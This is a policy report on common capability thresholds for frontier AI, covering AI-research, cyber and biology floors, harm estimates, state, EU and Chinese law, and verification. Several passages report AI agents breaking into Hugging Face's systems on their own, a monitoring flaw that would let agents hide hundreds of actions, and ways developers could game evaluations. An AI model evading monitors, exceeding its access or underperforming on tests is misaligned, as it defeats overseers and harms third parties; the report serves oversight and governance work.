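As it stands, the floor is a poor early warning. A company crosses it only after making 15 months of normal progress in three months. Anthropic declared its own research threshold met in November 2026, although its reported pace was only about twice that of a year earlier. Anterola and colleagues note that the floor also lags, since a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. They see this caution as a reason for every company to accept the floor, but it also delays the warning.

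It is also difficult to show that AI caused the acceleration. The index measures how fast scores rise, and they might rise faster because a company bought more chips. The researchers suggest checking whether models are improving unusually fast at AI research tasks, and whether the computation used for training and experiments has jumped. These checks could make one explanation more plausible, but they would not separate the two if performance on those tasks and computation increased together. A company could get better evidence by withholding its newest model from some randomly chosen research teams and comparing their results with those of the other teams. This would slow its progress somewhat, and the teams would probably learn from one another.

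As a fallback, Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, because it leaves society less time to prepare for other risks. This is reasonable, but it replaces the companies' threshold with a different one, because OpenAI's wording requires the model to cause the acceleration and Anthropic's requires automation to be a plausible cause. The measure can also miss AI's contribution, since the ratio would stay at one if AI only kept progress from slowing.

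### Cyberattack: one completed run

The policies have less in common on cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's threshold describes severe added harm, and Anthropic has no threshold. Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold close enough to harmonise, but found no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level.

Their floor uses the simulated network with 32 steps. A developer must add safeguards once its model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The testers must fix the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance, and each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens. The budget is fixed because models get further with more tokens. As tokens become cheaper, more attackers can afford larger budgets than the test allows, so the floor will become less strict in practice.

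The researchers did not want one lucky run to decide the result, so they stated the rule in terms of a confidence interval. A model crosses the floor if the lower end of the exact 95% interval for its success rate is above zero. But this is true after any success at all. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is the rate *p* at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once:

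1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.3%

The lower end of the interval is zero only if every attempt fails, so the rule is the same as "any completion counts" and the interval adds no protection against a lucky run. The researchers would have to require a lower end above some positive level to get that protection. At 5%, for example, a model would need three successes in ten, so GPT-5.5, with two, would not have crossed the threshold. The researchers rejected this option because any positive value is harder to defend than zero.

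A single success is still a sensible trigger for an early warning. A model can't guess its way through 32 connected steps as it might guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so one genuine completion shows that it has the ability. Testers should read the record of the run to rule out a fault in the simulation. The number of attempts needs more attention, because a model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of crossing the floor in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A company that wants to stay below the floor would therefore prefer fewer attempts.

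Above this floor, Anterola and colleagues outline two further levels, one for finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and one for breaking into well-defended systems without help. They give no score for either. They consider the first already reached for open-source software, where TitanCA, a system that coordinates several AI agents, found 203 confirmed and previously unknown vulnerabilities.

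### What the cyber harm model adds

The researchers also estimated how much damage a model like Mythos Preview could do. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divided it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind they multiplied the extra attempts that AI would make possible by the chance of success and the harm per success. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it:

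5,000 extra attempts × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60% comes from a later test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed the simulated network in six of ten attempts, rather than the three first reported. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an API, a connection that lets other software use it. The estimate depends on how the developer releases the model, which Anterola and colleagues represent with an exposure factor that equals one for a public API.

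| Release condition | Exposure, low-skill attackers | Exposure, state-level attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Vetting keeps out most unskilled criminals, but a state can pose as a legitimate customer. The researchers compare each total with $1 billion, a figure from California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public API's (1 ÷ 67.9). This target is the most useful part of the model because an auditor could test "trusted access" against it, by measuring how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often jailbreaks work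 and how easily criminals can take over approved accounts.

The $1 billion comparison is weaker than it looks because the legal figure refers to damage from one incident, while the estimate adds up many small crimes over a year, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The $1 billion figure is also only 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime, so any tool that helped criminals even slightly would exceed it.

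Most of the other inputs are guesses. The researchers chose the division among the ten kinds of attack so that it would total $500 billion. They also chose the number of extra attempts, most of the success rates and all the exposure factors, for which they cite no sources. They acknowledge this and are confident only that a public API exceeds $1 billion. Their conclusion about vetted access is much less certain, because it would reverse if the true exposure factors were a little more than three times their estimates.

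The ransomware figure shows how much depends on such choices. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, instead of using the simulated network, gives 8.4% rather than 60%, which would cut the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. On the other hand, the calculation gives AI's higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing attackers also used the model, their success rate would rise from the assumed 50% to 60%, and the added harm would be much larger:

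(55,000 × 60% − 50,000 × 50%) × $4 million = $32 billion a year

The harm model also does not support setting the floor at the first completed attack. Phishing, fraud and simple malware account for $49.65 billion of the total, and none of that depends on the simulated network. By the researchers' figures, a model that never completed the network would still add $49.9 billion through a public API. They acknowledge that the floor does not depend on the dollar figures and justify it by the change they saw in 2026, when models began to complete the whole attack. That change is a good reason to look more closely at such models, but it does not show that the risk became intolerable then.

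The figure for internal use covers only people who misuse or steal the model. It leaves out actions that agents may take on their own, such as breaking into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Biology: similar wording but no usable test

The companies' lower biological thresholds are more alike than their cyber thresholds. All three concern help for people with limited skills or resources, and Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to known weapons. But Anterola and colleagues could not derive a common minimum from these thresholds. The shared wording can also be difficult to apply. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its lower threshold.

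The researchers found no test that models have yet to master, that several organisations have validated, and that covers an attack from planning to release. The Virology Capabilities Test still leaves strong models room to improve, but it covers only one stage. Models already score near the maximum on OpenAI's long written questions, which deal with planning. Anthropic's trials with human experts come closest to covering the whole process, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

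High scores on the planning tests are weak evidence of overall danger if a later stage still stops most attackers. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and all the later stages together succeed once in 10,000 attempts. An AI model that made planning certain would only double the overall chance of success, while one that raised the later stages to one in 1,000 would multiply it by ten. The missing piece is therefore an estimate of how much AI helps at the practical stages, where people have most often failed. The researchers want experts to estimate this for each stage, with a range of uncertainty. Their proposed floor would require safeguards if the 90th percentile of the simulated results exceeded a level fixed in advance. If that level were a doubling of the overall chance of success, safeguards would be required when there was at least a 10% chance that AI had more than doubled it.

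This rule would be cautious because uncertainty alone could trigger it. If the expert estimates had the same centre and spread as the result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (1.3-fold uplift, range 0.69 to 2.35), their 90th percentile would be about 1.9, just below the trigger, even though the trial found no clear effect. A larger trial with the same central estimate would narrow the range and move the 90th percentile further below the trigger, giving companies a reason to pay for better studies.

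The main difficulty, which better studies would not remove, is that nobody can check experts' judgements about sophisticated biological attacks against outcomes, because there have been almost none. Experts can still make these judgements more consistent. Forecasts of cybercrime, by contrast, can be compared with records of real attacks. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design could also change the barriers by making practical skill less important. A group led by FAR.AI is working on the missing estimates for the EU.

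Comparing biology with cyber suggests that shared measurement matters more than shared wording. In biology, the companies use nearly the same wording for their thresholds but have no common test. In cyber, one company has no threshold, but a public institute runs a test that could apply to every model.

### Objections to a common floor

Anterola and colleagues call their research floor a "minimum common denominator", and critics could object that it is simply the lowest standard anyone will accept. If companies have thresholds at two, three and five times the trend, a floor at five changes nothing for any of them. The companies at two and three could even relax to five and still say they meet the industry standard. Supporters can reply that the floor would bind new developers and stop existing ones from loosening their thresholds beyond it, which has some value given how often Anthropic has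 changed its research threshold. Each company could also promise to keep any stricter threshold unless it publicly justifies a change.

These replies make the floor more useful, but they don't show that it is safe. A floor derived from company policies reflects only the limits that companies have already accepted. To judge whether those limits are enough, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, as Koessler and colleagues proposed. This objection applies less to the cyber floor, because it would impose a duty on a company that has no cyber threshold.

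Developers could also game a fixed test, since they would want low scores on it. They could prompt the model badly, run few attempts or train it to refuse. An outside tester who controls the attempts and has a version of the model without refusals could prevent most of this. The research floor is easier to avoid, because it depends on release dates. A model that scored 31 points more than its predecessor would be at 5.2 times the trend if the company released it after 134 days, but only 4.2 times if the company waited another 30 days. Anterola and colleagues would therefore prefer to count from the day a model is available inside the company, a date outsiders would have to audit. Developers do have a commercial reason not to hide progress, since high benchmark scores attract customers.

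Tests can become obsolete before anyone adopts them. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both passed the proposed cyber floor three months before the researchers published it. The floor no longer distinguishes between the leading models, but it would still apply to smaller developers, and to those that publish their models' weights, as they catch up. The companies would need a procedure for adding higher levels, and every revision would be another chance to weaken the rule. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe mostly wanted risk models updated after events such as the release of a much more capable model, not only on a fixed schedule. Floors could be updated the same way.

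Another problem is that a company can leave a domain out of its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that listed some capabilities for investigation because their thresholds and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic promised to settle these in a later version and mentioned defensive uses as a possible reason for milder safeguards. Cyber operations were on that list, but the February 2026 rewrite dropped them without setting a threshold. If a common minimum covered only the domains in every company's policy, any company could remove a domain by dropping it from its own policy. Anterola and colleagues avoid this by including cyber anyway, but their minimum then depends on both their judgement and the companies' commitments. Their three domains also leave out most of the Beijing list's concerns about replication, power seeking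 and deception.

### Other routes to common thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum has offered its members shared terms for types of threshold, but it has not set shared levels. It wrote that thresholds for acceptable risk should follow a discussion among many parties, and it did not settle how companies should combine different types. Shared terms make policies easier to compare, but two companies can both adopt "capability thresholds" and still act at very different levels of capability. Pistillo's proposal for a standard list of precursory capabilities would go further, since companies would at least test for the same skills.

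Chinese institutions have taken two approaches. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote their own yellow and red lines, which other developers can adopt. Z.AI adopted them with changes for open models. The World Internet Conference wants countries and companies to agree on how to test before they agree on which results are too dangerous. Its November 2026 report recommends common rules for classifying risks, setting test conditions and presenting results, along with shared test tasks and joint red teaming. Countries would begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and would only "gradually explore" mutual recognition of the results.

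This order makes sense for states that distrust each other, because they can compare results without first agreeing on a limit. Government institutes from several countries have already run joint tests, and in February 2026 their network published points of agreement on automated evaluations. Without a threshold, though, a government could accept another's results and still do nothing about them. The report recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for severe risks, but its proposals for cooperation don't specify what those thresholds should be. Contributing companies include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Two contributors came from SaferAI, which developed the risk-modelling method that Anterola and colleagues apply, so the two approaches could draw on the same experts.

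Some researchers would replace the fixed score with a probability. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that several of them helped develop. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to estimate the chance that harm will exceed a set level, given a model's abilities, attackers' behaviour and society's defences. A high enough chance could trigger an audit or a pause. The estimate would take improvements in defences into account, which a score on a simulated computer network cannot.

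The drawback is complexity. If a yes-or-no event depends on ten others, experts may have to supply 2¹⁰, or 1,024, separate probabilities for it. Two groups that draw the diagram differently may also get results that can't be compared, which is the problem a common minimum is meant to solve. Jackson and colleagues expect thresholds fixed in advance to need simpler, more repeatable models. They also warn that many current methods cover only part of the possible harm and so give a lower limit. A regulator could use such an estimate to show that a threshold has been crossed, but not to show that it hasn't.

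A common minimum could also govern who may use a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing thresholds mainly set requirements for developers and rarely specify which customers may obtain a capability. It proposes using the same thresholds and evaluations to assign access to different tiers of user. This would address the release conditions that dominate the cyber estimates, but companies would first have to agree on the thresholds and would have to trust each other's checks on customers' identities.

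## What laws require of the companies' thresholds

The American states that regulate frontier AI have so far let each company choose its own thresholds, with fines for ignoring them, although a legislature could impose a common minimum on companies that would not agree to one themselves. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first and has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, will phase in during 2027 and 2028. The EU's AI Act also relies on thresholds that companies write, but the European Commission can challenge them. Chinese regulators check generative AI services before release, but mainly for dangers that these thresholds do not cover.

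| Law | Companies covered | Who sets the threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates | The company, subject to challenge | Safeguards, or no release if the risk is unacceptable | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
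| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | The company | Whatever its framework promises | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act | As in California | The company | As in California | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois: SB 315 | As in California | The company | As in California | Yearly auditors from 2028 and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
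| China: Interim Measures | Generative AI services that could sway or mobilise the public | No threshold for catastrophic capabilities | Not applicable | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service |

### The state laws

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evade the control of its developer or user.

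This resembles a red line, but a company does not break the law by creating such a risk. California law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine which dangers the framework has to address, but they don't limit how much danger a company may create. Anterola and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they write that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. A company has to describe how it applies safeguards and then follow that description.

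The definition leaves out much of the danger from cyberattacks. It counts expert-level help only for weapons of mass destruction, so a model that helps human hackers is usually outside the definition if they supervise what it does. Because the damage has to come from a single incident, the phishing, fraud and simple malware that dominate Anterola and colleagues' estimate would rarely qualify either.

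A developer needs a framework only if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $500 million a year. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has to publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents, but only developers above the revenue threshold can be fined for failing to do so. An independent start-up with billions in investment and little revenue could therefore build a model as dangerous as OpenAI's without publishing any thresholds.

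Because the states enforce the promises a company writes for itself, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. If a company promises safeguards once its model completes three of ten simulated attacks, the Attorney General can prove a breach by counting the completed attacks. A breach is much harder to prove if the company promises to act when the model's ability becomes "significant". New York's Act partly addresses this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, whereas California only requires them to describe their approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, but the Act does not expressly let it set a capability threshold for every company.

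New York's legislature came closer to setting a common limit. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article with text close to California's.

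The fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

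California may also struggle to discover violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Large developers do send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. In New York and Illinois, developers need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

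Crossing a capability threshold in testing does not count as a critical safety incident. These incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, except when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face merely because agents had entered another company's systems. When an incident qualifies, a developer has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require a report within 24 hours.

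### Audits of companies' promises

Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as the most significant difference from the other two states' laws. The company chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors may see the unredacted versions of published documents. The company then has 30 days to publish the audit report with appropriate redactions and send a copy to the state.

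Under the Illinois General Assembly's rules, the auditor judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. Such an audit would reveal that a company had skipped a promised test. But an auditor who thinks a threshold is dangerously high has no duty to say so if the company has kept to it. A yearly audit may also come months after a model's release.

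California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Senate Bill 813 provides for independent verification organisations to assess AI models and systems from January 2027. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

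An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have published minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards for auditors to apply. The advanced standards could have given outsiders a shared way to judge whether a company's thresholds were good enough. But the minimum standards would have covered only compliance with existing state law, which contains no common capability limit.

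### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress had still not passed comprehensive AI legislation when Keith (2026) reported on the dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

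The administration has since added a legislative framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. Pre-empting such state laws generally takes an act of Congress, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

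On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The common floor that Anterola and colleagues propose has the same structure. However, the pre-emption clause concerns duties to disclose, audit and report, so a federal minimum for them could still leave every company with a different capability threshold.

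Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws is more protective, which is hard if one requires better audits and the other requires faster reports. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what Congress will do about AI, and they expect that states may move faster.

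### The EU's risk tiers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

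The Act does not define a dangerous level of capability either. The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice explains how a company can meet its duties. The code is voluntary, but signatories may use it to demonstrate compliance, and other companies have to do so another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

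Signatories to the code must address four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This applies even if a company's voluntary policy omits one of them, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy omits a threshold for cyberattacks. For these risks, a company defines tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached, and estimates when its models might exceed the highest tier they have reached. These estimates, like an early warning threshold, give the regulator time to prepare. The code also provides for lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which a company can tie to training compute, stages of development or wider access for users.

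The company then states its acceptance criteria, meaning how it will use the tiers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The criteria must include a safety margin for weak tests, changes in the sources of risk, and safeguards that work less well than expected. This margin is broader than the one below a red line because it also accounts for safeguard failures. If the risk is not acceptable, the company commits not to proceed until it has reduced the risk.

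Suppose a company's first cyber tier covers models that can complete all 32 steps of the simulated corporate network, and the company decides that such models are acceptable only for vetted customers. Its testers may not have elicited a model's full ability, so the company might add a margin by requiring vetting from 25 steps. The code prescribes neither number. Another company could choose 30 steps, and the Commission would have to judge whether both margins were adequate.

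Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, request safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Schwab and colleagues recount doubts about how much these powers will matter. Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Another argument is that companies can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. The counterargument is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so following them worldwide would be cheaper for signatories than customising models for each market. This counterargument is more convincing for training and testing than for access controls, which a company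 can easily vary by country.

### A threshold raised just before a release

Suppose a company's framework requires extra cyber safeguards when a model completes at least one of ten simulated attacks. Its new model completes two. On 1 March the company raises the threshold to three, and on 10 March it releases the model without the safeguards.

In California, the company must publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, so it could wait until 31 March, three weeks after the release. By 10 March it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The summary might show how the model performed, but SB 53 does not expressly require it to mention the old threshold. The company must not make a materially misleading statement about its compliance, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

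SB 53 sets no standard for the justification a company must publish when it changes a threshold. A company could write that its rivals use a higher threshold, and the Attorney General would have no clear basis in the Act for calling that inadequate. If a company released a model that its current threshold ruled out, it would break its own framework and risk a fine of up to $1 million. It could probably avoid the breach by raising the threshold first and publishing a justification.

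The company could still break its framework by failing to follow its own procedure for updates, which the framework has to describe. This would happen if it had promised that the board would approve any new threshold and the board did not. An employee responsible for these risks could report this to the Attorney General, and SB 53 would protect that employee from retaliation. But the Act gives nobody the power to stop the release, and the only court orders it provides for are ones that protect whistleblowers.

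New York has the same 30-day rule, and Illinois will have it from 2028. An Illinois auditor could check whether the company had followed its procedure for updates, but only after customers already had the model.

A signatory to the EU code would have to explain the change sooner. It must record how and why it changed its framework, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. By the time of release, it normally must also submit a report on the model that justifies accepting the remaining risk and describes the safety margin. So besides raising the threshold, the company would have to argue that a model with two successes in ten is safe to release without the extra safeguards.

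The Commission could find this argument unconvincing, test the model and demand safeguards or a withdrawal. But companies do not need its approval before releasing a model, and nine days would leave it little time to intervene. Its decision would probably come after 10 March, which would be too late if the company had already published the weights. A company that has not signed the code would not have these deadlines for sending documents, but it would still have duties under the Act.

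### China's risk levels and early warnings

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers matters such as core socialist values, discrimination, individual rights and reliability. A Chinese regulator can therefore keep a model off the public market, but the Measures contain no test for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.

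Official Chinese documents that discuss catastrophic dangers are mostly guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee and China's computer emergency team updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It grades risks by where and at what scale people use a system, and by how intelligent the system is. Zhang and colleagues describe the framework as non-binding. The updated Cybersecurity Law is binding and now includes language on AI risk monitoring and assessment, but Zhang and colleagues report no capability threshold in it.

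The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. Separate guidelines for generative AI divide incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend automatic monitoring of user inputs and model outputs. "Early warning" here mainly means noticing an emergency as early as possible, whereas a Venice-style threshold applies before that, to test results.

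The closest thing to a common numerical limit is China's GB/T 45654, a recommended standard of April 2025 that sets quantitative evaluation thresholds for generative AI services. Its 31 risk categories concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability, not dangerous abilities, so it is weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on capabilities. It does show that a government can apply the same numbers to every company once it has agreed on what to measure.

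### From keeping a promise to meeting a limit

The American laws make it harder for companies to break their commitments quietly, but companies can still replace them. The EU goes further because the Commission can decide that a threshold is too lax even if the company has followed it. If the Commission applied the same standard to several companies, its decisions could gradually establish a common limit without new legislation. This would depend on how much of its reasoning the Commission published, since companies would need to know the standard to follow it.

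The next scheduled reviews in California are unlikely to have this effect. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, taking into account whether outsiders can check who is covered. SB 53 does not require the department to recommend a dangerous capability level.

The shared American definition of catastrophic risk would be a better starting point. It already specifies the severity of the harm, so legislators could turn it into a risk threshold by adding a maximum likelihood, and into a capability threshold by agreeing on a risk model and a test. Extending that limit to Europe would be harder, because research cited by Schwab and colleagues found no direct counterpart to California's "catastrophic risk" in EU rules.

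## How governments could check compliance and what would follow a breach

A limit on capability, whoever sets it, is useful only if an outsider can discover that a model has crossed it. The outsider would have to establish four things:

- the model that testers examined is the one the company uses;
- the testers drew out its full ability;
- the safeguards work as the company claims;
- nobody has trained another model without declaring it.

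Measuring a model's abilities and ruling out an undeclared model require very different kinds of access. Testers can measure abilities with a copy of the model and enough computation, but inspectors checking for an undeclared model have to search for something the company or country says does not exist.

### What each kind of check can show

To confirm that a company is using the model that testers examined, a regulator can record a hash of its weights. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. But a matching file in storage does not show which model answers customers. An inspector could therefore pick past answers at random and try to reproduce them with the registered weights. If a company secretly used another model for 1% of requests, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

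1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The inspector would need complete records of the requests, and a way to tell whether a mismatch in the answers came from a different model or from small numerical differences between computers. Even a perfect match would not prove that the old test results still hold, because the same weights can do more with new tools.

Tests of the finished model also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does this kind of work, but the incident supports it. If governments kept a register of training runs, they would know when to ask for tests of unfinished versions, although the register would contain only the runs that developers declare.

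State testing institutes have some advantages in drawing out a model's full ability. They can keep their tests secret, so developers cannot train models on the answers, and they can use intelligence about real attackers. A low score still gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, however skilled the testers are.

Outsiders have to attack safeguards to find out whether they work, preferably with knowledge of how the company built them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring system this way from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said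 it had repaired all the flaws affecting safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The exercise shows that outsiders can find weaknesses the company has missed, but not that none remain. It covered the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July.

Audits and safety case reviews have different limitations. Audits like those Illinois will require mainly show whether a company kept its own promises. Safety case reviewers can find gaps in the argument, but they usually depend on evidence the company selected.

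The best way to look for an undeclared model is to track the chips needed to train it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explain that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could trace sales, watch electricity use, inspect data centres and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to find out whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. They would need continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips themselves.

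Scher and colleagues would allow no cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which their plan requires approval for a training run. It would take about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which they would ban training. But 100 such clusters, working together without loss of speed, could reach 10²⁴ in a week. They would cost about $50 million, which is little for a government. Real clusters would lose time exchanging data over long distances, so the limit would make cheating slower and easier to notice, but still possible.

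Checks on chips also miss progress that comes from better methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These restrictions would be much harder to verify, because a new algorithm doesn't require a warehouse or an unusual supply of electricity.

### The checks that exist

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order telling a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process for testing models before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the resulting framework secret, and that the process has operated through government pressure without published criteria. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which abilities lead to a review or what result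 would count against a release. De Mooy compares this with export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish capability thresholds while keeping its assessment methods secret.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, adds a promise of outside assessment. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece that calls for licensing, says the signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is voluntary and nonbinding. The companies promised to identify and correct safety problems, but *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, says the accord does not require them to inform regulators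 and sets no reporting deadlines. A company could therefore comply without telling any official that its model had crossed a threshold.

Embedded evaluators could see much more, because they work inside a company while it trains and uses its models. Anthropic promised in September to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

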